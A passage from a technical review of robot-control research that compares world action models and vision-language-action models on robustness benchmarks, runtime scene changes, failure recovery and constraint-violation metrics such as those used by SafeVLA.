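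*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang et al.) applies the same seven factors to the 50 two-arm tasks of RoboTwin 2.0. The resulting benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, has 2,500 episodes for each factor and 2,500 with nothing changed.

| Factor | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin 2.0-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Outside camera up to twice as far away, moved around the scene, or turned by 2–10° | Head camera up to 15% closer and turned by up to 5° about each axis |
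| Start position | Arm joints away from their usual starting angles | Joints of both arms off by up to 13°; grippers sometimes almost fully open or closed |
| Language | Irrelevant context, descriptions in place of object names, or a desired outcome in place of a command | The same three types, with 50 wordings per task |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | The same four properties |
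| Background | New textures for walls, floor and table | New textures and random tints |
| Noise | Motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog, glass distortion | The same five types |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target object in a new position | 3 to 15 extra objects; task objects shifted slightly and turned by up to 15° |

The same factor can vary widely in one benchmark and only slightly in the other. Some LIBERO-Plus cases move the camera far around the scene, but Zhang and colleagues left that kind of movement off by default.

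Neither benchmark changes the position of the wrist camera, which helps any system that has one. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, with and without a wrist camera. On the camera cases, the version with a wrist camera scored 56.4% and the version without one scored 10.4%. This 46-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between VLAs and WAMs below.

The filtering of LIBERO-Plus may also have made it harder for VLAs than for systems built differently, because Fei and colleagues discarded cases that existing models solved easily, and nearly all of those models were VLAs. The effect is probably small, since OpenVLA-OFT's camera score was 59.7% before the filtering and 56.4% after it.

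Both benchmarks change one factor at a time, but in a real kitchen the light, the clutter and the camera may all change together. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each pair. If two changes acted independently, a robot that keeps 80% of its successes under noise and 60% under a camera change would keep 48% (80% × 60%) under both. The measured results were consistently worse than independence would predict. Single-factor scores therefore probably overstate how well a robot will perform when several things change at once.

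### LingBot-VA leads on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus

Zhang and colleagues ran two VLAs (π0.5 and X-VLA), the WAM LingBot-VA and the hybrid Motus on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. All scores are percentages.

| Condition | LingBot-VA | Motus | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1 | 87.0 | 78.4 | 65.6 |
| Camera | 28.9 | 21.6 | 45.6 | 23.2 |
| Start position | 36.2 | 85.0 | 27.6 | 65.2 |
| Language | 87.3 | 83.2 | 74.4 | 64.4 |
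| Light | 89.0 | 84.6 | 49.6 | 63.1 |
| Background | 91.3 | 84.4 | 71.7 | 58.6 |
| Noise | 80.9 | 43.1 | 64.9 | 49.7 |
| Layout | 87.9 | 82.8 | 56.8 | 34.8 |
| Total | 74.2 | 71.5 | 58.6 | 53.1 |

The total is an average of all eight conditions, including the clean one. Over the seven perturbed conditions alone, LingBot-VA averages 71.6%, Motus 69.2%, π0.5 55.8% and X-VLA 51.3%. Which model ranks first depends on the measure. LingBot-VA has the highest success rate under perturbation, Motus has the highest retention (80%, against 78% for LingBot-VA), and X-VLA has the smallest drop (14 points).

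LingBot-VA leads π0.5 by 15.8 points in the perturbed scenes, but it also leads by 13.7 points in the clean ones, so most of its lead reflects better performance on RoboTwin generally. Part of the clean gap may also come from differences in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had to fine-tune π0.5 on RoboTwin themselves, while the other three systems came as released checkpoints already fine-tuned on it.

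LingBot-VA and π0.5 differ much more on individual factors than in their totals. Changing the light lowered LingBot-VA's score by 3 points and π0.5's by 29. Clutter and moved objects lowered their scores by 4 and 22 points, respectively. The clutter result is consistent with *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a comparison of released WAMs and VLAs in simulation, where the WAMs often disturbed distractor objects less than the VLAs did. The paper describes its evidence as associative, not causal.

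Moving the camera slightly closer and turning it by a few degrees lowered LingBot-VA's score from 92.1% to 28.9%, well below π0.5's. Unusual start positions lowered it to 36.2%, and π0.5 did even worse. The same start positions lowered Motus's score by 2 points and X-VLA's by less than half a point, so being a WAM or a VLA doesn't determine how well a model handles them.

### π0.5 leads on LIBERO-Plus

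On LIBERO-Plus, Zhang and colleagues compared more systems, combining their own runs with published results. The table below shows six of them. GE-Act is a WAM, ABot-M0 is a VLA, and VLA-JEPA is a VLA also trained to predict future states in human videos. The total here excludes the clean score.

| Condition | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | ABot-M0 | GE-Act | VLA-JEPA | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
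| Clean | 96.9 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 98.1 |
| Camera | 75.4 | 75.8 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 64.2 | 23.4 |
| Start position | 77.5 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 77.0 | 67.7 | 89.7 |
| Language | 85.6 | 81.7 | 86.4 | 77.4 | 88.1 | 75.7 |
| Light | 96.9 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| Background | 94.6 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 86.0 | 93.4 | 96.0 |
| Noise | 89.7 | 92.7 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 65.8 | 62.7 |
| Layout | 85.7 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 83.9 | 71.8 |
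| Total | 85.7 | 82.2 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 77.9 | 71.4 |

Small gaps in this table deserve little weight, because π0, the predecessor of π0.5, appears twice in the full version, with totals of 53.6% and 69.4%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that WAMs are strong under changes of light, noise and layout, and weak under changes of camera and start position. This is a fair description of each WAM's own scores but a less accurate comparison with VLAs, at least on LIBERO-Plus. Cosmos Policy has the highest camera score in the study, and π0.5 beats both WAMs on light and layout. Noise is the only category in which both WAMs beat π0.5, by 3 points and 1 point.

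The two WAMs trail most clearly on new backgrounds, a factor the summary omits. Both score lower there than all four of the other systems in the table. Zhang and colleagues saw a possible reason in the images that Cosmos Policy predicted. With some unusual backgrounds, these images were badly distorted and had the wrong colours, and a policy that relies on such a prediction is likely to choose poor actions.

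### Does video pretraining explain the pattern?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the WAMs' strengths to their backbones. A video generator has already learned how scenes change over time, so on their account it needs only light fine-tuning to control a robot. A vision-language model has learned mostly from still images, so a VLA built on one has to learn about motion from large and varied robot datasets.

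Cosmos Policy fits this account well. It had no robot pretraining, yet it came within 3.5 points of π0.5, which was pretrained on a great deal of robot data. When noise corrupted the camera image, Cosmos Policy's predicted frames still showed the moving arm clearly.

Other results fit less well with the idea that a video backbone protects a system from noise. Motus, which contains the video generator Wan2.2-5B, scored lowest under noise on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. Fast-WAM is built on the same generator, and it also scored lowest under noise, at 67.2%, when Wang and colleagues ran six systems on LIBERO-Plus for *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. The system in *Faster-WAM* (2026) shares this backbone and matches Fast-WAM on clean LIBERO, but improves broadly on it under the LIBERO-Plus changes. How developers connect the action network to the backbone evidently matters as well.

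It is also unclear why knowledge of motion should help with unfamiliar lighting, since a pot slides the same way under a yellow lamp as under a white one. Web video may help simply because it contains so many kinds of lighting, in which case a large enough collection of still images might help as much.

The best evidence for the backbone account comes from an experiment that adds a WAM to a VLA. *World Pilot* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave ABot-M0 two extra inputs from a frozen copy of Cosmos Policy: an encoding of the predicted scene and a rough version of the planned movement. The total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 80.5% to 84.7%. The scene encoding still helped when it came from a video model that had never learned robot actions, which suggests that the video pretraining itself was useful.

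Unexpectedly, the camera score rose by 22 points, from 60.4% to 82.8%, while the start-position score fell by 7 points and the layout score by 2. Zhang and colleagues had concluded that video pretraining offers little help when the geometry of the scene changes. Lin and colleagues suggest that it does help with camera changes, because web videos show the world from many viewpoints. The 22-point difference is hard to dismiss, even though the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because they took ABot-M0's scores from its own paper.

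Training on ordinary robot data also reduces camera failures. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful episodes from altered LIBERO scenes, and its camera score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new camera angles were only 5° away from those in the test, so the test views were no longer very unfamiliar. The score for start positions, which the new data did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

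In controlled experiments, *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that further training on recordings of people and robots also helps WAMs, mainly by improving performance outside the training domain. Video pretraining is therefore one of several plausible causes. Another is unequal training data, which a later section discusses.

### Six systems under one protocol

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* is the more carefully matched comparison because Wang and colleagues ran every system themselves on the same test cases. They average the six non-language factors of LIBERO-Plus into one robustness score and report the language factor separately. The last column comes from LIBERO-Para, a test of reworded instructions.

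| System | Kind | Six-factor average (%) | Worst factor (%) | LIBERO-Plus language (%) | LIBERO-Para (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 85.31 | Camera, 70.63 | 85.97 | 71.33 |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | 80.47 | Start position, 52.56 | 89.07 | 70.50 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | VLA | 78.78 | Camera, 57.03 | 91.09 | 82.24 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | VLA | 75.12 | Start position, 38.40 | 83.88 | 74.26 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | VLA | 73.91 | Camera, 40.22 | 89.02 | 75.73 |
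| Fast-WAM | WAM | 70.69 | Camera, 44.65 | 66.99 | 51.16 |

These six systems' scores span only 1.58 points on clean LIBERO, but their robustness averages span 14.62 points and their LIBERO-Para scores span 31.08. Among the three systems whose runs qualify for strict comparison, the corresponding ranges are 1.36, 14.62 and 23.10 points.

Clean scores predicted robustness poorly. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest clean average but came fifth under perturbation, while π0.5 had the lowest clean average and came first under perturbation. The rank correlation between clean and perturbed scores is −0.37, but with only six systems this is weak evidence of a general pattern.

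The two WAMs came second and last in robustness. They have little in common except weakness on backgrounds, where Cosmos Policy scored 84.9%, Fast-WAM 66.6% and every VLA more than 90%. Each of the six systems scored lowest on changes to either the camera or the start position. These changes alter where things are relative to the arm and the camera, so a movement copied from training ends up in the wrong place. Lighting changes don't affect these positions, and the six systems averaged 95% on them.

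### Rewording the instruction

Robustness to rewording is hard to test because a robot can often guess the task from the scene, for example when a kitchen scene appeared in training with only one task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *LIBERO-Para* by using the LIBERO-Goal suite, whose ten tasks all start from the same arrangement of objects. They generated 4,092 rewordings of the ten instructions and changed nothing else.

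Some instructions reword the action ("fire up the stove") and some reword the object ("turn on the cooktop"). Others are indirect requests, including hints such as "the stove is still off". According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 870 instructions reword only the action, 259 reword only the object, and the other 2,963 reword both.

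All seven VLA configurations that Kim and colleagues tested lost between 23 and 52 points when instructions were reworded. Changing object names caused the most failures. One version of OpenVLA-OFT scored 90.0% when the rewording kept the object's name and 41.7% when the name was replaced. Kim and colleagues also compared the arm's path in each failed episode with its average path in successful ones. The path was clearly different in 80% to 96% of failures, depending on the model, so the robot had apparently set out to do the wrong task rather than doing the right one badly.

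Kim and colleagues also propose a score, PRIDE, that gives more credit for success on difficult rewordings. It measures the distance between an original instruction and its rewording as

$$\text{PD} = 1 - \left(\alpha S_K + (1-\alpha) S_T\right)$$

where $S_K$ is the similarity in meaning of the main words, $S_T$ is the similarity of the grammar and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5. A success earns PD and a failure earns nothing. On this measure, π0.5 falls from 71.4% to 65.4%, while a smaller model called VLA-Adapter falls from 46.3% to 36.1%, because more of its successes were on easy rewordings.

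Wang and colleagues reproduced the plain success rate for π0.5 almost exactly, at 71.33%. Fast-WAM matched π0.5 on clean LIBERO but fell to 51.16% on LIBERO-Para, the largest drop of the six systems. Learning to predict video evidently doesn't teach a system to recognize synonyms such as "stove" and "cooktop".

Wang and colleagues measure these drops from each system's average over all four LIBERO suites, although LIBERO-Para uses only one, LIBERO-Goal. Measured from the LIBERO-Goal score, the drop for GR00T-N1.7 is 25.0 points rather than 23.6. The order of the six systems stays the same.

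### Why two language tests disagree

The language cases in LIBERO-Plus and the rewordings in LIBERO-Para are both meant to measure how well a robot copes with unfamiliar wording. They ranked the same six systems differently, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The same systems came first and last on both tests, but Cosmos Policy came second on one and fifth on the other. Its lead over Xiaomi-Robotics-0 for second place was only 0.05 points, and swapping those two would raise the correlation to 0.77.

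There is stronger evidence that LIBERO-Para is harder than the LIBERO-Plus language cases. The six systems averaged 71% on LIBERO-Para and 84% on the LIBERO-Plus cases. Fei and colleagues had already suspected that high scores on their LIBERO-Plus language cases were misleading. When they deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO-Object. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because models tended to keep fetching the soup. They concluded that these VLAs largely ignore language.

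Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found that this is true of some suites and false of others. They gave the robot the instruction for a different task but kept the original scene and success condition. A robot that still succeeded had not needed the instruction. They then calculated the share of success that depends on language:

$$\text{language share} = \frac{\text{SR}_{\text{correct}} - \text{SR}_{\text{wrong}}}{\text{SR}_{\text{correct}}}$$

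The share for OpenVLA-OFT was 2% on LIBERO-Object and 100% on LIBERO-Goal. The share for π0.5 was 27% on LIBERO-Spatial, 67% on LIBERO-Object, 100% on LIBERO-Goal and 39% on LIBERO-Long. These are upper limits, since a wrong instruction can also mislead a robot that would have succeeded without one.

About three quarters of the LIBERO-Plus language cases come from the suites other than LIBERO-Goal, so a robot can pass many of them without understanding the new wording. A robot can't do this on LIBERO-Para, which probably explains much of the gap in difficulty. It may also explain some of the changes in rank, but Li and colleagues tested only π0.5 of the six systems, so there are no comparable results for the WAMs.

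How far a policy's score falls also depends on which words change. OpenVLA-OFT lost 10 points on LIBERO-Goal when Li and colleagues reworded the instructions but kept every reference to an object recognisable. It lost about 33 points on LIBERO-Para, where many of the object names change.

Sensitivity to wording is fairly easy to fix, at least in one old model. Rewording the instruction cut the original OpenVLA's success on LIBERO-Spatial from 85.6% to 47.6%. After Li and colleagues trained it for about another hour on the same demonstrations with 210 different wordings, rewording no longer reduced its success. A copy trained for just as long on the original wordings still lost 32 points. The retrained model still needed its instruction, so it had not learned to ignore language. The original model's sensitivity came largely from training on one fixed sentence per task. It would be worth retraining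 Fast-WAM the same way before blaming its video backbone for sensitivity to wording.

### Whether WAMs generalise better

These studies don't support a general advantage for either kind of system. A WAM leads on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, and a VLA leads on LIBERO-Plus. Cosmos Policy and Fast-WAM differ by almost 10 points in robustness, while Cosmos Policy and π0.5 differ by only 5. Wang and colleagues decline to attribute any of the differences they found to architecture, because the checkpoints also differ in training data, size and how they run. Their caution seems right, and it applies at least as strongly to the study by Zhang and colleagues, which combines results from several sources.

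A single WAM can have opposite strengths on two benchmarks. *Faster-WAM* lists LingBot-VA's LIBERO-Plus scores as 83.0% on start positions and 53.1% on backgrounds. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, LingBot-VA scored 36.2% on start positions and 91.3% on backgrounds. It probably handles new backgrounds better on RoboTwin because the randomised training scenes already include changed textures, which makes a new background fairly familiar. The difference in start-position scores is harder to explain. It could come from the robots, the sizes of the changes or the fine-tuned checkpoints, all of which differ between the two tests.

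The ranking can also depend on whose results one uses. On LIBERO-Plus, Zhang and colleagues put π0.5 ahead of Cosmos Policy, a WAM, by 3.5 points. Lin and colleagues put Cosmos Policy ahead, with 79.7% to 77.4% for π0.5. They ran Cosmos Policy themselves and took the π0.5 score from earlier work.

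## Changes and faults during a task

A robot that copes when a pot is moved before the task starts can still fail when the pot is moved the same way during the task. In the first case, the first camera image shows the pot's new position. If the pot moves while the arm is reaching for it, the robot is still executing an action chunk that the model computed from an older image. The next image will show the change, but by then the arm may be in a position from which no training demonstration reached for a pot in that spot.

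*CheckVLA* (2026) illustrates the delay with an object that slips in the gripper at step 15 of a 50-step chunk. An ordinary policy would not get a new image for another 35 steps. CheckVLA adds a world model that predicts the camera images during the chunk, and it calls the policy again when the actual images differ too much from the prediction. In the example, it calls the policy at step 20, and the new actions arrive at step 23. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) applies a similar check to a WAM, using the future that the WAM has already predicted.

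Prediction can also make a robot slower to respond if the system relies on a predicted scene after the real one has changed. LingBot-VA computes its next chunk while the arm is still moving. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) reports that the arm often drifted off course when this computation used outdated predictions, so the system updates them with recent real images. In tests reported in *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), LingBot-VA's success rate on LIBERO fell from 97.0% to 53.8% when it received one real image at the start and only its own predictions afterwards, even though nothing unexpected happened in the scene.

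A planner can work well from predictions when it receives only occasional real images. The planner that Alrasheed and colleagues tested stayed above 90% on close variants of its training tasks with up to ten control steps between images. Their VLA stayed below 30%, but it had scored only 25% on those tasks with normal images, so its result is weak evidence of how well it handles gaps between images.

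### Twenty runtime shifts in LIBERO-Pro2.0

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) alters the 40 standard LIBERO tasks with 22 static and 20 runtime shifts. Each runtime shift has a trigger function, $g(\tau_{0:t})$, which uses the episode's history up to time $t$ to determine when the change begins. For example, the target object moves while the robot is approaching it, and the destination moves after the robot has grasped the object. Fast and slow robots therefore meet the change at the same stage of the task.

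This produced 1,648 valid task variants. The researchers kept two tasks from each LIBERO suite for evaluation and used the other 32 for training data. They checked the variants in six rounds, running each one twice per round with π0.5 and watching the videos. They corrected or removed any that didn't work as intended. They tested 17 policies, including the VLA MolmoAct2, which tied for first with LingBot-VA.

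| System | Kind | Clean (%) | Static average (%) | Runtime average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| MolmoAct2 | VLA | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| LingBot-VA | WAM | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |

LingBot-VA has the best runtime average of all 17 policies, but MolmoAct2 and Cosmos Policy beat it under static shifts. Fast-WAM beats π0.5 by 4.5 points on clean tasks but trails it by 3.7 points at runtime.

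LingBot-VA's runtime lead comes from two of the 20 shifts, one in which an object blocks the destination and one in which an obstacle appears in the arm's path. It succeeded in 97% and 93% of these episodes, respectively, while none of the other 16 policies averaged more than 24% on either shift. Without these two shifts, MolmoAct2 would lead with about 83%, and LingBot-VA and π0.5 would each score about 80%. When the object dropped out of the gripper and landed within reach, LingBot-VA completed only about 1% of episodes, compared with about two thirds for π0.5 and MolmoAct2.

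These results come from eight tasks in one family of simulated scenes, so each task makes up an eighth of a typical score. The tasks are "held out" only from the benchmark's own training data, and the released checkpoints may well have trained on their original versions. The checks used π0.5, so the reviewers would have missed any fault that triggers properly on π0.5's usual path but misfires on another policy's path.

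### The same change before and during a task

Several static shifts also have a version that occurs during the episode. Each cell below gives the success rate when the change came before the episode, followed by the rate when it came during the episode. Both rates are averaged over the four suites.

| Change | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | Cosmos Policy | Fast-WAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object moves | 73.3 → 50.4 | 72.5 → 49.6 | 64.2 → 21.7 | 37.0 → 20.7 | 60.4 → 52.5 |
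| Destination moves | 64.2 → 77.9 | 62.5 → 65.0 | 51.7 → 26.7 | 15.8 → 16.2 | 56.7 → 29.2 |
| Camera moves | 0.0 → 16.3 | 16.3 → 44.6 | 38.3 → 75.8 | 0.0 → 16.6 | 6.3 → 60.8 |

All five systems did worse when the target object moved during the task than when it had moved beforehand. When the destination moved during the task instead of beforehand, both VLAs did better, but Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA lost about half their successes. Most of LingBot-VA's loss came from the LIBERO-Object tasks, in which the robot puts groceries in a basket. It succeeded 95% of the time when the basket had moved beforehand and never when the basket moved during the task. On LIBERO-Spatial, it did slightly better when the destination moved during the task.

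The data can't establish that the WAMs keep acting on an imagined scene with the basket in its old place, because the paired shifts are of the same type but may differ in size or direction. Fast-WAM, which doesn't imagine the future when running, also did badly in both conditions.

Camera changes show the opposite pattern, probably because the static version affects every image in the episode. In the runtime version, the early images are normal, and in some cases the camera returns to its original position. A static test therefore can't replace a runtime test, even for ranking systems on a single kind of change.

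### Whether policies use new images

To find out whether policies respond to what they see after a change, the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* researchers froze the camera images just before it. The freeze lasted for an eighth of the model calls that the policy normally needs for the task. Because freezing the images can hurt a robot even when nothing changes, they also froze them in undisturbed episodes, and calculated a feedback gain:

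$$G = B_{\text{changed}} - B_{\text{undisturbed}}, \qquad \text{where } B = \text{SR}_{\text{live images}} - \text{SR}_{\text{frozen images}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of points that live images add to the success rate, calculated separately for episodes with the change and undisturbed episodes. A positive gain means that live images help more after a change than in undisturbed episodes.

The clearest positive result came from episodes in which the object was dropped. π0.5 succeeded in 65.3% of them with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones, a difference of 45.9 points. In undisturbed episodes, freezing the images lowered its success rate by only 5.2 points, so live images helped by 40.7 points more when the object was dropped. π0.5 evidently used the new images to find the object again.

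Averaged over all 20 shifts, however, the gain was negative for all five policies tested, ranging from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy scored −8.7 and −8.4. A policy can use new images and still have a negative gain. When the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with frozen ones, but its gain was −46.1 points because freezing the images lowered its success rate by 51.5 points in undisturbed episodes. The gain is strongly negative when a policy normally depends on new images but fails under a shift with or without them.

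Live images sometimes lowered the success rate. With an obstacle in the path, Cosmos Policy succeeded 9% of the time with live images and 50% with frozen ones, and three of the other four policies also did better with frozen images. Perhaps the unfamiliar object disrupted movements that would otherwise have reached the goal. Some of the robots may also have hit the obstacle on the way, which LIBERO's original success condition doesn't penalise.

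Another experiment in the same study tested how many of the shifts require new images. After each change, the researchers had the robot replay actions from an undisturbed episode. For π0.5, this succeeded more than 95% of the time on nine of the 20 shifts, including camera failure, changed lighting, delayed images and a reworded instruction. On these shifts, a robot only has to keep bad input from disrupting its actions. The replay never succeeded when the target object had moved or dropped.

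The runtime average therefore combines the ability to ignore a fault with the ability to respond to a changed scene. Five shifts clearly need a response: a moved target, a moved destination, a blocked destination, a blocked path and a dropped object. Averaged over these five, LingBot-VA scores 54%, π0.5 48%, MolmoAct2 46%, Fast-WAM 23% and Cosmos Policy 22%. The two VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, score about twice as high as two of the WAMs, Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy. The third WAM, LingBot-VA, leads only because of its scores on the blocked destination and blocked path. Neither LingBot-VA nor MolmoAct2 was tested with frozen images, so that test can't explain their high scores.

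Longer-lasting image faults reduce success much more. *LIBERO-VPro* delayed, froze or replayed the images from one camera while the other stayed up to date. Under these faults, LingBot-VA averaged 34.5% success, π0.5 20.5% and Fast-WAM 17.0%, although all three scored at least 97% without them. On a real Franka arm, delaying the external camera by one model call cut π0.5's success at picking and placing from 10 of 10 trials to 2 of 10. The same delay made no difference on a simpler task, moving an object across the table.

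### How often to take a new image

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested whether more frequent images would help on the same five shifts by having each robot execute only part of its chunk before the next call. Average success rose from 21.6% with whole chunks to 24.1% with half chunks, then fell to 19.2% with an eighth of a chunk. Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy, which have the longest chunks (32 and 16 actions), benefited most from shorter intervals. The other three policies produce eight or ten actions per chunk. An eighth of a chunk is four actions for Fast-WAM and only one for π0.5.

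*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why very short intervals can fail. The study trained π0.5 to pick a red cube off a conveyor belt and compared two checkpoints. The checkpoint with less training did best when it got a new image every five actions, while the longer-trained one did best with a new image every 15. The longer-trained policy barely moved at the start of each chunk. If it got a new image too soon, the scene looked almost the same, so it repeated the slow start and the arm stayed almost still. Consecutive chunks may also not join smoothly, which makes the arm jump. A benchmark that fixes one interval for all systems could therefore favour the checkpoint that suits that interval.

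Objects that keep moving are harder still. *RoboDyna* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, X-VLA and Fast-WAM on 30 simulated tasks with rolling, bouncing and spinning objects, after training them on the same 3,500 demonstrations. Each succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes. Fast-WAM could predict simple motion but struggled with complex interactions, and more accurate predictions didn't consistently come with higher success rates. π0.5 acted for three seconds between images and Fast-WAM for about 1.4 seconds, so comparing them doesn't isolate the difference between a VLA and a WAM.

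Predictions may be more useful for timing. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) uses a WAM to predict when the gripper will grasp or release an object, so the system doesn't have to generate a new plan every time the target moves. This approach beat the other methods in the study's simulated and real tests without further training of the WAM.

### Recovering from a failure

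*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested pausing the robot after a change and returning the arm to its earlier pose. Returning the arm changed average success by less than three points for four of the five policies. Pausing raised it by 19 to 28 points for the same four, but this is weak evidence of recovery. With an obstacle in its path, π0.5 scored about 21% without a pause and 91.3% with one. With a pause, it also scored the same 93.1% under ten different faults. These scores are close to its score with no changes or faults, which suggests that the pause outlasted the disturbance or kept it from taking effect.

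*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from failures that policies caused themselves. It contains 2,178 situations collected from six models and sorted into four levels, from a missed grasp that only needs another attempt to an obstruction the robot must clear first. On the easiest level of LIBERO-Spatial, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT recovered 40.8% of the time, while two policies built on video models recovered 16.7% and 7.4% of the time. No policy exceeded 12.4% on the hardest level of any suite. Recovery also got worse as chunks grew from four actions to 32. This is compatible with *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, where success fell at intervals of one to four actions.

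Liu and colleagues report that the two video-based policies recover more consistently than the VLAs. The consistency score is one minus the standard deviation of recovery rates across tasks, so a policy that never recovers gets a perfect score. The two video-based policies mostly recovered less often than the VLAs, so their higher consistency scores don't show that they are better at recovering.

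Recovery rates on a real arm are low too. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), π0.5 had the highest rate of the four policies with reported recovery rates, correcting itself in 31% of the situations where recovery was possible. SmolVLA did so in 3%.

### Combined shifts and training on them

As on LIBERO-Plus, some combined changes were harder than the scores on single changes would suggest. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 succeeded 77% of the time when the destination moved and 65% when the object dropped. When both happened, it succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two effects were independent.

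Some of the other combined results look less trustworthy. Combining a tighter opening with a change of object colour reduced all five policies' scores to between 9% and 13%, although each policy had scored at least 69% on either change alone. One task in eight is 12.5%, so perhaps only one of the eight tasks was still possible. No policy scored above 87.5%, or seven tasks in eight, on any of the 20 combinations, even when the policies handled each change well on its own. The 1,648 variants that people checked contain only single shifts, and the combinations need to be checked in the same way.

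Training on the shifts helps, but unevenly. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 demonstrations covering ten of the shifts, plus 800 ordinary ones. On the eight test tasks, which had appeared in training only in their original form, average success under those shifts rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from tasks with an obstacle in the path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8% with moved cameras, and by two points with moved destinations. The researchers did not give another copy of π0.5 the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations, so these small gains may have other causes. The obstacle gain is too large to be explained by extra training alone. The resulting success rate also exceeds LingBot-VA's 91% on the same pair of shifts, so a VLA can evidently learn to get around obstacles from demonstrations, without predicting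 video.

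## Constraint violations

A robot that knocks over a glass while putting a pot on the stove can still get full marks, because the success condition usually concerns only where the pot ends up. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu et al., 2026) makes this criticism of BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of long household chores whose scores depend only on the final states of the objects. The paper argues that such scores give little information about safety and can exaggerate how well a robot performs.

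A constraint violation is an event that the task forbids, even if the robot reaches the goal. Physical constraints forbid the arm from hitting anything, pressing too hard, moving too fast, exceeding its joint limits or entering a forbidden zone. A simulator can check these from positions, speeds and forces. Semantic constraints depend on what the objects are or on the instruction. For example, putting a pot on a hot stove is normal cooking, but putting a power bank there with the same movement could start a fire.

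### Maximising reward under a cost limit

Researchers usually write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. The robot should earn as much reward as possible while keeping each kind of cost below a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\right] \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

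Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $c_i$ is the cost of the $i$th kind of violation and $b_i$ is its limit. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a simulated mobile robot to find objects, pick them up, or do both in homes with hazards such as narrow corners, crowded fragile objects and active stovetops. Each violation added one penalty point. The training method multiplied these points by a weight and subtracted the result from the reward. It raised the weight while the average number of points was over its limit and lowered it otherwise. The main baseline was FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task success alone.

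| Task | FLaRe success (%) | FLaRe cost per episode | SafeVLA success (%) | SafeVLA cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2 | 12.4 | 86.5 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2 | 7.1 | 92.8 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5 | 43.4 | 63.7 | 8.1 |

The study's headline figure is an 83.58% reduction in cost. This matches the reduction in the sum of the three tasks' costs, so it mostly reflects the last task, which accounts for more than two thirds of FLaRe's total. The difference was even larger in scenes where the robot had practically no chance of completing its task. FLaRe's average cost in these scenes was 71.7, much of it from repeated collisions, compared with 2.2 for the policy trained with cost limits.

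A limit on expected cost still permits a lot of harm because it applies only to the average. A policy limited to an average of one collision per episode could have 99 episodes without a collision and then one with 100. *SafeVLA* set its limits at 20% of FLaRe's cost, so training never required the robot to avoid violations completely. On the hardest task, its cost still averaged about eight points per episode. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises this approach for leaving some violations in place or making the robot too cautious. It estimates the set of states from which the robot can stay safe, and trains the policy to pursue the task inside that set and to recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, this reduced cumulative cost by an average of 57% compared with *SafeVLA* and achieved a higher success rate.

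### Violation rate, cost, severity and safe success

The simplest measure is the violation rate, the share of episodes with at least one violation. Cumulative cost adds up the violations in an episode, and severity measures how far the robot went past a limit. Safe success counts only the episodes in which the robot completed the task without a violation:

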